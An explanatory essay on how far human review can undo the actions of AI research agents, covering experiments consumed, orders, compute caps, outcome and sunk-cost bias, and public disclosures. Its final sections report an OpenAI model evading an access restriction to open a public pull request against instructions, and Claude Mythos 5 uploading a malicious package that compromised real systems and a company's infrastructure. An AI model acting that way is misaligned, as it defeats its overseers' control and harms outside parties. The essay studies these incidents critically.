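# Irreversible side effects of AI research agents that act before human review

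## What can a reviewer still decide after an AI research agent has acted?

An AI research agent is an AI system that carries out steps of scientific or technical work itself, using software tools or laboratory equipment, rather than only advising people. Its actions have side effects, meaning changes in the world beyond its own report, such as a used sample, a sent message or a charged account. A person can control the agent through prior approval, where it acts only after the person agrees, or through retrospective approval, where the person accepts or rejects work it has already done. A laboratory may well prefer retrospective approval because waiting for a human at every step slows the work, but rejecting the work afterwards cannot undo everything the agent did.

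In an invented example, a chemistry group asks an agent on Monday to find out whether a cheap additive raises the yield of a reaction the group runs often. Over the next four days the agent analyses three years of the group's yield data, runs a plate of 96 small reactions on the group's robot, has the purchasing office buy $400 of a reagent, posts its analysis code online, and emails the first yields to an expert at another university with a question about the mechanism. On Friday the chemist who leads the group reads the agent's report and rejects it. How much the rejection changes depends on the step.

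- The analysis ran on a copy of the data. The chemist deletes the output, the original files stand as they were, and apart from some computing time her rejection undoes the step completely.
- The plate has consumed its starting material. She can keep the 96 yields out of the group's findings, but she cannot refill the wells or get back the robot's working day.
- The reagent left the supplier's warehouse on Thursday. Until then she could have cancelled the order for a fee. Now she can try to return the bottle, and if the supplier refuses, the group owns $400 worth of something it may not want.
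- The code sits in a public repository, which she can take down in a minute. Anyone who copied it in the meantime still has it.
- The expert has read the email. A second message can say that the yields are unreliable, and it is worth sending, but the expert still knows which additive the group is testing.

An action is restorable if the acting party saved the earlier state and can put it back exactly, as with the analysis. It is compensable if nobody can erase it but somebody can make up for it at a known, bounded cost, as when the supplier cancels an order for a fee. It is irreversible if it leaves a consequence that nobody can take back or make up for, as with the disclosure to the expert. Real cases need finer grades, partly because an action can change class while it waits for review, as the reagent order did between Wednesday and Friday.

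### What agents do unattended in 2026

Parts of that invented week are already routine and others are still experimental, with the computational work furthest along. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), the company's own account from July, describes researchers who hand literature searches, database queries, data curation and analyses to agents and get results back in minutes. One of the company's agents, AlphaEvolve, runs unsupervised. A person supplies a problem written as code and a way to score solutions, and AlphaEvolve then generates candidate algorithms, keeps the highest scorers and uses them to produce the next generation. In a field like materials science, its best candidates are only leads, since someone still has to make the catalyst and measure it. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist whom the company interviewed, expects scientists to start their working day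 by reviewing what their agents ran overnight, which would make retrospective approval a daily habit.

Physical work is further behind. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of literature up to the end of August, Zhu and Cai (2026) conclude that robotics and self-driving laboratories (where software chooses the experiments and automated equipment carries them out in repeated cycles) have proved feasible within bounds but have not been shown to run reliably unattended in open settings. They also find stronger evidence that agents can reach more tools and devices than evidence that anyone can verify what the agents did or recover from it. Their most recent example is Anthropic's August 2026 preview of a common driver layer through which agents could find and operate many kinds of programmable equipment. The preview shows that the interface exists but provides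 little evidence of how well it works. *Agentic AI in Research*, an undated handbook page from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes fully autonomous research agents as largely at the pilot stage and advises researchers to treat their end-to-end results as leads to verify.

So it is plausible that all five steps will run together without a human in the near term, but this isn't common now. Even an agent with only one email account is enough to create the review problem, though.

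### Judging a claim and authorising an act

On Friday the chemist has a claim and an act to review. The claim is that the additive raises the yield by, say, eight percentage points. Its truth does not depend on when she checks it, so she can still judge it on Friday or next spring, provided that the instrument files, the code and some leftover sample survive. The act is the agent's email to the expert. She can conclude that the agent should not have sent it, and she may be right, but she can no longer decide whether it is sent. If she approves of the email, she is endorsing it or taking responsibility for it, because it is too late to permit it.

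A reviewer has to judge the result and the agent's actions separately, because a correct yield figure may rest on a purchase that nobody should have allowed, and a proper experiment may produce a wrong figure. Zhu and Cai point out that when an agent's tool call matches the reference answer in a test, the match does not show that anyone authorised the action or that it had the intended effect. They call a system "verifiable" only if people can check success, compliance with policy and important side effects against evidence outside the model's own account. The chemist needs such evidence too, because if she has only the agent's summary, she may not find out about an email she would have objected to.

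The group arguably approved the email in part on Monday, when it gave the agent an account to send from. But it was approving emails in general, probably without picturing this message to this person. On Friday, the chemist can restrict which emails the agent sends only for the weeks ahead.

A reviewer still has considerable choice after the agent has acted. She can refuse the result, so that it enters no paper or shared database. She can order a repeat if enough starting material remains, though this uses a second plate. She can repair some of the damage by returning a bottle the agent ordered, taking down code it released or sending a correction to an expert it contacted. She can also tell co-authors, the purchasing office and anyone outside who received something from the agent what happened. Disclosure does not undo the damage, but it lets other people protect their own interests. Zhu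 and Cai argue that people affected by an agent need their own channels for notice, challenge and remedy because they never delegated anything to it.

Finally, she can change what the agent may do next by taking away its email account, capping its spending, or requiring it to stop and ask before it contacts anyone. Her review has its full force here because it comes before the actions it affects. Repeating an action or repairing its effects is also a new action with its own side effects, so she can approve or refuse it in advance, which she could not do with the original.

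### Why judgment after the event is less independent

If the additive works, the email to the expert looks like initiative, but the same email, sent on the same information, might look like a leak if the plate comes out blank. Psychologists call this outcome bias, the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out even when you know everything relevant that the decision-maker knew.

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) is the classic demonstration, in five experiments, that people judge a decision partly by how it turned out. In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and lengthen his life, but it kills 8% of those who have it.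 The decision's average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all 140 matched pairs of ratings, students rated the decision higher after a success in 44.3% of pairs and after a failure in 9.3%. When asked whether outcomes should count, seven of the last eight students said no, but all seven still showed the bias.

Participants reading a medical story might suspect that the doctor knew more than they did. Baron and Hershey therefore used gambles on a fair roulette wheel in their third experiment and told participants that the gambler had no further information. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the choice of an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 at an average of 7.5 after a win and −6.5 after a loss.

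The fifth experiment is the closest to the chemist's position, because it measured willingness to delegate. Each of 111 students read about a fellow student who chose card decks for both of them, with a red card winning them $20 each. They then said whether they would let that person choose again. In one pair of conditions, the fellow student drew first from a deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary one. Switching is the worse choice after a win, since a red card is evidence that the unknown deck holds many red cards, and the better choice after a loss. Yet after wins, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the person decide and one became less willing, while after losses, three became more willing and 12 less willing.

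These samples were small. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 online participants, fixing their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Each participant saw only one outcome, as a reviewer of real work would. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure, a larger gap than in the original study, though the different designs make the two gaps hard to compare. Only 44 participants said that outcomes should not count, and even their ratings differed by 0.64 standard deviations between success and failure. The replication tested only one scenario, and no group rated the decision without knowing the outcome, so it cannot show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

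Outcomes are sometimes relevant to judging a decision, as Baron and Hershey acknowledge. A judge who does not know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably treat a bad result as a hint of bad reasoning, and the results of many similar decisions show something about the odds. The chemist may therefore consider a string of failed plates when she sets next month's permissions, but she should not treat one good yield as proof that the email was a sound decision.

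Money and effort already spent can also sway a reviewer's decision. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked students to imagine running an airline company that had put $10 million into a radar-evading plane. With the project 90% complete, a competitor brings out a plane that is faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the last 10% of the budget to finish. When the company had spent nothing so far and an employee proposed the same plane, only 10 of 60 would put in the last $1 million of research funds. Earlier spending also made the plane seem more likely to succeed. In a follow-up, the average estimate of its chance of financial success was 41% with the prior investment and 34% without it. However, only the first plane was nearly complete, and people may simply like finishing things. A field experiment with season tickets at a university theatre avoids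 this problem. Buyers who paid the full $15 used an average of 4.11 tickets in the first half of the season, against 3.32 and 3.29 for buyers who had received random discounts of $2 and $7. The difference had disappeared by the second half.

Later experiments with other set-ups mostly point the same way, with some failures.

- Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, replicated a 2001 study by Dilip Soman with 821 participants and found that both sunk money and sunk time swayed a choice between projects. Soman had found the effect there only for money.
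- Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021), in *Evaluating the sunk cost effect*, let people earn a lottery by working and then offered them a strictly better one. 23% kept the worse lottery, and ordinary attachment to what one owns accounted for only about a third of the effect.
- The record is poorer for a related experiment by Barry Staw (1976), in which business students put more money into a failing option when they felt responsible for having chosen it. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts to repeat it, one failed and one mixed.

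Arkes and Blumer also quote a nuclear industry executive who described a strategy of getting plants under construction before opponents noticed, so that by the time they challenged the licence there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". An agent can put the chemist in a similar position without intending to. By Friday the robot has run the plate and the bottle is in the fridge, and running a second plate can seem like the way to avoid waste.

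None of these experiments involved AI agents or the people who review their work, so applying them to the chemist is an inference, and it could overstate the problem. She is an expert with a log to read, while the participants were mostly students and online workers judging short stories, and Aiyer and colleagues cite later research suggesting that seniority weakens outcome bias. She also did not spend the money herself, and an agent's spending may not influence a reviewer as strongly as her own would. But the bias persisted in people who rejected it in principle, so good intentions are unlikely to protect her much. Baron and Hershey suggest reviewing a decision that turned out badly from the point of view of the person who made it, at the time. Before looking at the yields, the chemist could read the agent's log up to the moment before it sent the email and decide whether she would have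 approved sending it.

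## What is used up when an agent runs experiments, orders materials or spends compute?

The chemist's agent used up a single plate before she read its report. Failed experiments have always used up resources, but an agent can run hundreds of plates between human decisions. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran a laboratory with the language model GPT-5, and their published figures show how much such a system uses and which decisions people still made.

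### Six rounds with GPT-5

The project set out to make protein more cheaply by cell-free protein synthesis, in which the protein-making machinery of broken-up bacteria works in a tube or well instead of inside living cells. Each reaction combines cell extract and DNA with many salts, sugars and other ingredients, and the best proportions are hard to guess. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe a repeating cycle:

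1. GPT-5 designs a plastic plate with 384 small wells. It chooses 78 mixtures, each of which goes into four wells, and the rest of the plate holds standards and controls.
2. A program checks the design file.
3. Ginkgo's software turns the file into instructions for robots in Boston. They dispense the ingredients, incubate the plate (usually for 20 hours) and measure how brightly each well glows, since the test protein is a green fluorescent one.
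4. The measurements go back to GPT-5, which writes laboratory notes and designs the next plates.

Staff prepared and loaded the reagents and wrote the protocols that the robots followed. The paper does not describe anyone approving plates one at a time. The team completed six rounds, numbered 0 to 5, in six months.

| Round | Plates | Different mixtures | How the team chose among valid designs | What people changed |
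|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Grades from a second language model | Reformulated reagent stocks |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Grades from a second language model | None reported |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Grades from a second language model | Began adding reagents that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | At random | Gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis tools and the benchmark paper; improved the DNA and cell extract |
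| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | At random | None reported |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Grades against a rubric written by experts | None reported |

The best mixture made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best earlier recipe, which came from Michael Jewett's research group. It also yielded 27% more protein per litre. These figures come from follow-up tests in small tubes that staff filled by hand. It is unclear how much of the gain is due to GPT-5, because the biggest improvement came in round 3, when several things changed at once. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Jewett called the winning recipe "broadly similar" to his own. The recipe may not work for other proteins. When the team tried one of its top mixtures on twelve of them, only six came out in amounts large enough to see by a standard laboratory method.

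The published totals do not agree. Smith and colleagues report 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures in their results, but over 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures in their discussion. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) uses the larger pair. Both pairs give about 62 mixtures per plate, so the larger one probably includes around 100 additional plates rather than counting the same plates differently. Those plates might be follow-up tests or trial runs, but the paper's main text doesn't explain the difference. It also doesn't explain why the mixtures in the six rounds add up to only 28,008. Repeats between rounds can't be the reason, since they would make the number of unique mixtures smaller than the sum.

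The number of wells is a better measure of consumption than the number of mixtures. The 480 plates had room for almost 150,000 test reactions of 20 microlitres each, or about three litres in total. At the benchmark recipe's $1,676 per litre, the ingredients would cost roughly $5,000, or $10 per plate. This estimate is rough because GPT-5's early mixtures may have cost more, and it excludes the plates themselves, the liquid left behind in the equipment and the robots' time. But it suggests that losing the ingredients of any single plate would cost little.

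### What the automatic check let through

The checking program compared each file with a schema, a formal description of what a valid design must contain. It checked the plate layout, the standards and controls, the number of copies of each mixture, whether the reagents were in stock, and whether their volumes were within the permitted range. The team had GPT-5 generate twice as many designs as needed because some would fail. Rejecting a file at this stage uses a little computing and no cell extract. OpenAI says the purpose is to prevent "paper experiments", which look plausible in text but can't be carried out by the robots.

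Two of the 480 designs passed the check but were found to be fundamentally flawed after the robots had run them. In one, GPT-5 had overridden the fixed volume of a buffer to make room for other ingredients, so the wells held more liquid than the specification allowed. The team then added a rule against this. In the other, GPT-5's code converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand, so the mixtures contained only glucose and ribose and produced no protein. Simulating the protocol first might have caught one or both errors, as a later section discusses.

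The figure of two in 480, though low, counts only plates with a gross mistake. A plate can also be well formed and run perfectly but not be worth running, because its mixtures are too close to ones already tested or because no result could change what the team does next. The schema had no rule against such plates. In rounds 0 to 2, a second language model acted as principal investigator, criticising and grading each design, but the grades don't seem to have made up for the missing rule. Smith and colleagues found top mixtures among both high-graded and low-graded designs, and costs kept falling in the two rounds without grading. They therefore could not establish that better grades meant better experiments.

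A human reviewer would not necessarily have chosen better. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* quotes a description of experimental design as a "hard-hard problem", meaning that a good solution is hard both to produce and to verify. If so, asking a scientist to approve every plate might have delayed the work by months and saved few plates.

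The noisy data in round 0 were a more preventable loss. Four wells with the same mixture should give nearly the same yield, but in its early notes GPT-5 criticised plates on which the spread between copies exceeded 40% of the average. With that much noise, a mixture that appears to be a third better than its neighbour may differ only by chance. Ginkgo's staff traced the problem to the ingredients. They diluted some stock solutions so that the dispenser could measure them more accurately, changed others to stop solids forming, and tested the results by hand. The median spread fell to 17%. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* cites this as evidence that the process was not purely autonomous.

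Round 0 used 146 plates, 30% of the total. The paper does not report how many had run before the staff fixed the stocks. A pilot of a few plates would probably have exposed the problem, since a spread between copies shows up on any plate, whatever mixtures it holds.

People also approved purchases in advance, while GPT-5 decided how much of each purchase to use. GPT-5 suggested so many new reagents in its notes that the team asked it to rank them. Staff then bought those that were commercially available and added them to the list GPT-5 could choose from. In round 2, GPT-5 used them sparingly. Buntz quotes Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty as saying that people set the objective and the "experimental guardrails" at the start and left the design details to GPT-5. Campaign limits are bounds on the method, materials, samples and budget that a person approves once for a whole series of experiments.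 They control the size of the loss fairly well, but they don't ensure that the agent uses the materials sensibly.

### Reagents, instrument time, samples and waste

What a rejection can still recover depends a great deal on what the experiment consumed.

Ordinary reagents are the easiest case because the laboratory can buy more at a known price, which makes their use compensable. But the replacement may not be identical. Ginkgo's cell extract came in batches, and a better preparation method contributed to the jump in round 3, so a repeat with a fresh batch can differ from the original even when the recipe is the same. In that round, Smith and colleagues began giving GPT-5 reagent lot numbers and other records that could help it notice such differences.

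Instrument time is harder to replace, because other people want the same machines. When Ginkgo's laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20. A pointless plate can therefore delay another group's plate and change the conditions of that group's experiment. The reviewer who later rejects the pointless plate may never hear about the delay.

The problem is worse where access is scarce. *This AI scientist can run an X-ray experiment* (Poltorak, 2026) describes an agent from Arun Bansil's team at Northeastern University that sets up X-ray experiments, runs them and changes its approach as it goes. Large X-ray facilities give visiting groups fixed blocks of time, and a group whose agent spends its block on the wrong sample may wait months for another, even if it can pay for one.

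Some samples cannot be replaced. If an agent uses the last of a patient's biopsy or a slice of ice core on the wrong test, the loss is irreversible, even if the test costs only a few dollars. The obvious protection is to keep part of the sample out of the agent's reach, so that enough material remains for a better test if reviewers reject the first one.

Waiting for approval can also destroy perishable samples. Suppose the agent thaws a tube of cell extract at six in the evening and then stops to ask whether it may run the plate. If the chemist answers the next morning, the extract has probably lost much of its activity whether she agrees or refuses, so the agent needs her approval before the thaw. Dividing the extract into portions before freezing it, as Ginkgo did, helps because thawing one portion commits only that portion.

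Hazardous products and waste differ from the other items in this section because the experiment produces them rather than using them up. Even if a chemist rejects the result, she still has to store, neutralise or pay to remove what the reaction made. The cost of dealing with it is limited while everything stays in its container, but may not be once a product escapes into the air or the drain. An agent that picks reactions for their yield has no reason to consider disposal unless someone includes it in the agent's limits.

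Even harmless ingredients can escape during an automated experiment. At the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley that makes inorganic powders, every attempt at one compound failed because an ammonium phosphate ingredient broke down in the furnace and evaporated. Because the robots handle samples in open air, the A-Lab's team had allowed only target compounds that it expected not to react with oxygen, carbon dioxide or water.

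### The A-Lab's corrected claim

The A-Lab is better known for a dispute about what it had made. Its software generates recipes from published syntheses, and robots mix and heat the powders. Machine-learning models then identify the compounds in the product from its X-ray diffraction pattern, the set of peaks its crystals produce. If the target compound makes up half of the product or less, an algorithm generates another recipe. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) presented the first 17 days of results.

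Leeman, Liu and colleagues, chemists at Princeton and University College London, reviewed all 43 of the claimed successes in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that none was new. The A-Lab had produced 41 of them autonomously, from 58 targets, and the other two had needed human help. About two thirds were probably known compounds in which different atoms share positions at random, whereas the predictions had put each kind of atom in its own fixed place. The chemists also judged that automated analysis of X-ray diffraction patterns was not yet reliable.

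The A-Lab's team gave up its claim of novelty but kept most of its claimed successes. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They re-analysed the patterns by hand, confirming 36 of 40 successes and leaving four inconclusive. They also dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The corrected paper, now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, reports that 36 of 57 targets were made. It counts a target as made even if its atoms are partly disordered, so the two sides still disagree in part over what should count as success.

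The A-Lab's researchers could correct the claim because they still had the diffraction patterns, but they could not recover the powder used in the experiments. The lab had tested 353 recipes, and only 30% of them produced their target.

Some of the other 70% were still useful. From its experiments, the A-Lab compiled a list of 88 reactions between pairs of ingredients. When a new recipe would pass through intermediate products the laboratory has already seen, the software can infer the result and skip the experiment, which can reduce the number of recipes to try by up to 80%. Ginkgo's schema had no such check on whether an experiment is worth running. The A-Lab's check happens before any materials go into the furnace, but it only catches recipes whose outcome follows from earlier results.

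Leftover products were also useful. Staff took some of the failed powders, ground them again by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, and two more targets formed. The four inconclusive compounds can't be identified by further study of their X-ray patterns, because the patterns could equally come from other known compounds. Someone would need to measure the powder in another way, which is only possible if the laboratory still has it.

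da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, read the episode as a warning about sidelining human judgment. That seems right for the published claim. A chemist who checked every pattern before submission might have kept the word "novel" out of the title. By then, however, the 17 days were over. To save materials she would have had to check during the run, because the software's reading of each pattern determined what the robots did next. If the software wrongly reports success, the search for that compound stops too early. If it wrongly reports failure, another batch goes into the furnace.

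Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes how a jammed rack, a spilled sample or a missing ingredient halts the A-Lab's overnight work and alerts a graduate student by email and Slack. These are mechanical faults, so a misread pattern would not trigger the same halt.

### When an order can still be cancelled

An order for materials becomes harder to undo in stages. Terms differ between suppliers, but the usual sequence looks like this:

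| Stage | What a refusal can still achieve |
|---|---|
| Basket or draft | Deletes the order at no cost |
| Waiting for the purchasing office | Stops the order at no cost |
| Sent to the supplier | Cancels it, free or for a fee, if the supplier has not started work |
| In production or packing | May still stop a stock item; often too late for anything made to order |
| Shipped | Starts a return, if the supplier accepts one |
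| Delivered and opened | Usually nothing, and the laboratory may also have to pay for disposal |

How long an order can be cancelled depends on the supplier's schedule, which the reviewer may not know. A bottle from stock can ship the same day. Synthetic DNA is made for one customer, so the supplier can't sell it to anyone else once production has begun (DNA orders may also go through legal screening, which a later section covers). Chemicals and refrigerated goods are often hard to return even unopened, because the supplier can't be sure how the customer stored them.

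In the invented example, the group could have avoided even the cancellation fee by letting the agent fill the basket and having a person send all the orders once a day. Each purchase would take a few hours longer, which matters little for a routine bottle but more for an ingredient that a running experiment needs that night. Campaign limits could cover such urgent purchases, with a list of permitted items and a maximum price.

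Some vendors want agents to take over purchasing. *The Metabolism of Science*, a blog post from the laboratory purchasing company Labviva, describes a scientist naming the part she needs and an agent handling the rest. The post presents this as a goal and reports no results, so it is weak evidence of what laboratories do now. In the GPT-5 project, staff did the buying. Scientific American reports that a scientist who submits an experiment to Ginkgo's commercial remote laboratory receives a cost estimate before deciding whether to proceed.

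Agents have made real deals outside research. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* describes a marketplace in which the language model Claude asked employees what they wanted to buy or sell, then created agents to negotiate for them. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, an average of about $22. One agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to one the employee already had.

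Mistakes like this do little harm at $22 a deal, but buying the snowboard is similar to submitting a well-formed plate that isn't worth running. The item existed, the seller agreed and the payment was presumably within bounds, so a check on those points would have let the purchase through. Catching the mistake required knowing what the employee already owned. A laboratory could connect its agent to an up-to-date inventory, which would make duplicate orders one of the easier errors to block.

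### Compute is spent as it runs

Compute can't be returned once it has been used. Providers charge for the text a model reads and writes, or for each hour on a machine, and they don't refund customers who dislike the results. A group that owns its computers may not get a bill, but the run still uses machine time and may keep a colleague's job waiting in the queue.

Compute is easier to control than a laboratory because all the spending can pass through a single meter and a program can stop it at almost any moment. Stopping a laboratory robot partway through a plate leaves some of the wells unfilled. With a spending cap, a person approves a maximum in advance, the agent decides how to spend within it, and the software ends the run at the limit.

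Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, caps spending and working time when it tests AI systems on unsolved mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. An AI system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In the official runs, a system may try each problem only once, and the attempt ends when it has spent $300 or worked for 72 hours (Epoch AI, 2026).

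Under these limits, one system can spend at most $20,400 on the 68 problems, and the paper's five systems at most $102,000 in total. Whoever approved the official runs could know that maximum before any of them started. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, solved two problems (3%). If it used its full budget on every problem, each solution cost $10,200. The true figure may be lower, but leaving failed attempts out of the price per solution would be misleading, because nobody knew beforehand which attempts would fail.

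A cap limits how much an agent spends, but it doesn't determine whether the spending is worthwhile, and it can end a run that was close to succeeding. People and AI systems have since solved 17 of the problems, so a failed $300 attempt doesn't show that its problem couldn't be solved. When a run hits its limit, the person in charge has to decide whether to extend it. That decision should depend only on what the next $300 is likely to buy, but the sunk-cost experiments in the previous section suggest that the $300 already spent will influence it too.

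A spending cap also has to cover the agent's total spending, and the agent must not be able to raise it. Suppose the chemist's agent rents machines at $30 an hour on Friday at 6 p.m., and its program crashes near the end of every run and starts again. By 8 a.m. on Monday it has spent $1,860 and produced nothing. A $200 cap would have stopped it in under seven hours. An email alert at $200 would have stopped it only if someone had read the email on Friday night. A cap on each task would not have been enough if the agent could split the work among ten helpers, each with its own $200. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes the $300 budget as a default, and the code for running the benchmark is public, so anyone who reruns it can choose a different figure, which is reasonable when that person also pays.

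## What cannot be called back when an agent publishes, deploys code or contacts people?

A wasted plate or an overrun computing bill mostly affects the group that runs the agent. But when an agent posts a result, releases software or writes to someone, people outside the group can copy, run or remember what they received, and the group's reviewer has no authority over them.

### Pull request 287

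The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest in training a small language model efficiently. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, describes a version in which contestants train a model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight specified processors. In another version, the fewest training steps win. Contributors submit their improvements publicly, so anyone can see the method behind a record. By April 2026, the contest's history credited AI agents with four recent contributions.

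OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes an internal test in which the company ran an unreleased model on the contest. The model, designed to work alone for very long periods, developed a new way of setting the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. Trainers usually lower the rate towards the end of a run, and the new method, PowerCool, lowers it along a power-law curve. OpenAI calls the improvement significant but gives no figure for it.

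OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The contest's instructions, however, ask participants to submit results on the code-hosting site GitHub as a pull request, a proposed change to shared code. The model followed the contest's instructions, got around a restriction meant to block outside access, and opened pull request 287 in the public repository, where anyone could read it.

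OpenAI says it closed the pull request "quickly" but doesn't say how quickly. Several participants had already seen it and used the method. Six successive world records, at 3,030, 2,990, 2,930, 2,925, 2,900 and 2,890 steps, cite pull request 287. One of the six came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the AI company Prime Intellect was testing on the speedrun. Opus found the pull request, built the method into its own submission and credited the source.

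The citations show that contestants used PowerCool, but not how much it contributed to each record. The count fell by 140 steps, or about 5%, between the first and the last of the six, and the later contestants presumably added ideas of their own.

The method spread easily because each record is the starting point for the next. Prime Intellect reports that it mattered a lot in its own runs to clarify early on that the agents should keep improving from each new record, not just beat 3,500 steps. An agent with that goal has good reason to study every new submission. Once one record included PowerCool, later contestants could pick it up from that record without opening pull request 287.

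### Why taking a post down doesn't undo the disclosure

Closing a pull request on GitHub rejects the proposed change but leaves the page readable. Deleting the page would have kept new readers away, but it would not have affected people who had already read it. The idea behind PowerCool fits in a sentence, so a contestant who had understood it could write the code again from memory. OpenAI also had no list of earlier readers to ask.

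Disclosure is irreversible because the information stays with everyone who received it. Even recipients who agree to delete a file can't choose to forget what it contained. A confidentiality agreement may stop a known partner from using the information, but strangers who read a public page haven't signed one.

Published material is easy to copy even when it is too long to remember. In March 2026, a routine update to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, accidentally put the tool's full source code into a public package. Built In's *What You Can Learn From Anthropic’s No Good, Very Bad Week* (2026) reports that developers had mirrored roughly 512,000 lines within hours. The leak was a release error rather than an agent's choice, but it shows how little time an owner has to withdraw published material before others copy it.

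Removing a page quickly still helps, since fewer people see it in ten minutes than in a week. But the first readers are the people who watch a contest's repository closely, and they are also the best able to use a new method. A quick removal might therefore keep most people from reading about the method but do very little to prevent its use.

An agent can also make things worse by trying to take information back. *Agents of Chaos*, a report of eleven case studies, describes an agent that was trying to keep something confidential but had no tool for deleting emails. It disabled its entire email client and did not reliably verify that the sensitive information was gone, so it lost the use of its email and may not have removed the information.

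The harm from a disclosure depends on what the agent disclosed. A commenter under the forum post *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* compares speedrun work in general to hobbyists finding better ways to grow *E. coli*, which is unlikely to help leading AI companies much, though contributors should watch for when they find something those companies would use. If that is right, OpenAI probably gave away little of commercial value. But taking the page down would have been just as ineffective if it had contained a collaborator's unpublished data or a patient's records. In the invented chemistry example, even the friendly email to the expert could do harm, because in many countries an inventor can lose the right to a patent by revealing the invention before applying.

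### When the unauthorised result is useful

The case is harder to judge because PowerCool worked. The contest exists so that people can share methods, its instructions called for a pull request, and other contestants benefited. A reviewer at OpenAI might well have approved the post if the model had requested review first.

That would not make the model's choice a good one. OpenAI does not explain why it wanted the results kept to Slack, but it may have had reasons that the model might not have known about, such as wanting to check the result first or to avoid revealing what an unreleased model could do. Either reason would apply whether or not PowerCool trains networks faster. The model could have respected both sets of instructions by posting to Slack and asking there whether to open the pull request. That would have meant a short wait, and OpenAI could still have decided whether to open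 it.

Closing the pull request achieved little because PowerCool was useful. Contestants would have ignored the method if it had failed. A reviewer therefore has the least power to contain a disclosure when the result is good. Outcome bias also makes her more likely to be lenient about how a good result got out.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues that the pull request mattered because six later records used it. He gives OpenAI credit for taking the model offline and publishing a candid account, but objects that the company seems unsurprised that its models look for ways around their restrictions. OpenAI says earlier models gave up on the pull request because they found no way out. Mowshowitz replies that failing to find one doesn't make the attempt acceptable. His standard is useful to reviewers because they can judge an attempt the same way whether or not it works.

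OpenAI treated the behaviour as a problem despite the good result. It paused internal access to the model over this and other incidents, then restored limited access after adding new tests and closer monitoring. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained them to remember better. Mowshowitz doubts that forgetting was the real problem, and OpenAI doesn't claim that forgetting explains pull request 287.

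### Code that runs on other people's machines

Published software, unlike a published method, can take effect without anyone reading it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), released ten days after OpenAI's disclosure, describes a case of this. During a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's network, the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model was also running without the monitoring and misuse filters that Anthropic applies to its public releases.

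The package was available for about an hour, and in that time it ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs packages to check them for malware. The model had no prior information that this company existed. It obtained some of the company's credentials through the package and used them to get into more of the company's infrastructure.

PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically. This stopped further downloads but changed nothing on the 15 systems that had already run it. Cleaning up after a malicious package can mean finding the code, replacing any stolen credentials and checking how they were used. Each system's owner has to do most of that work, and can't start before learning that the package ran.

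Anthropic learned of the package upload only when it reviewed 141,006 past test runs in late July. The review found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The company doesn't say when the model uploaded the package, so the delay could have been anything from days to months. OpenAI, by contrast, noticed its pull request while the contest was still dealing with it.

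Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then wrongly concluded that everything around it was simulated. In a simulation, the operators could have undone the upload by resetting the registry and every machine that used it, but the upload to the real PyPI was irreversible. An agent that decides for itself whether an action is safe can therefore understand the action correctly and still badly misjudge its safety because it is wrong about whether its environment is real.

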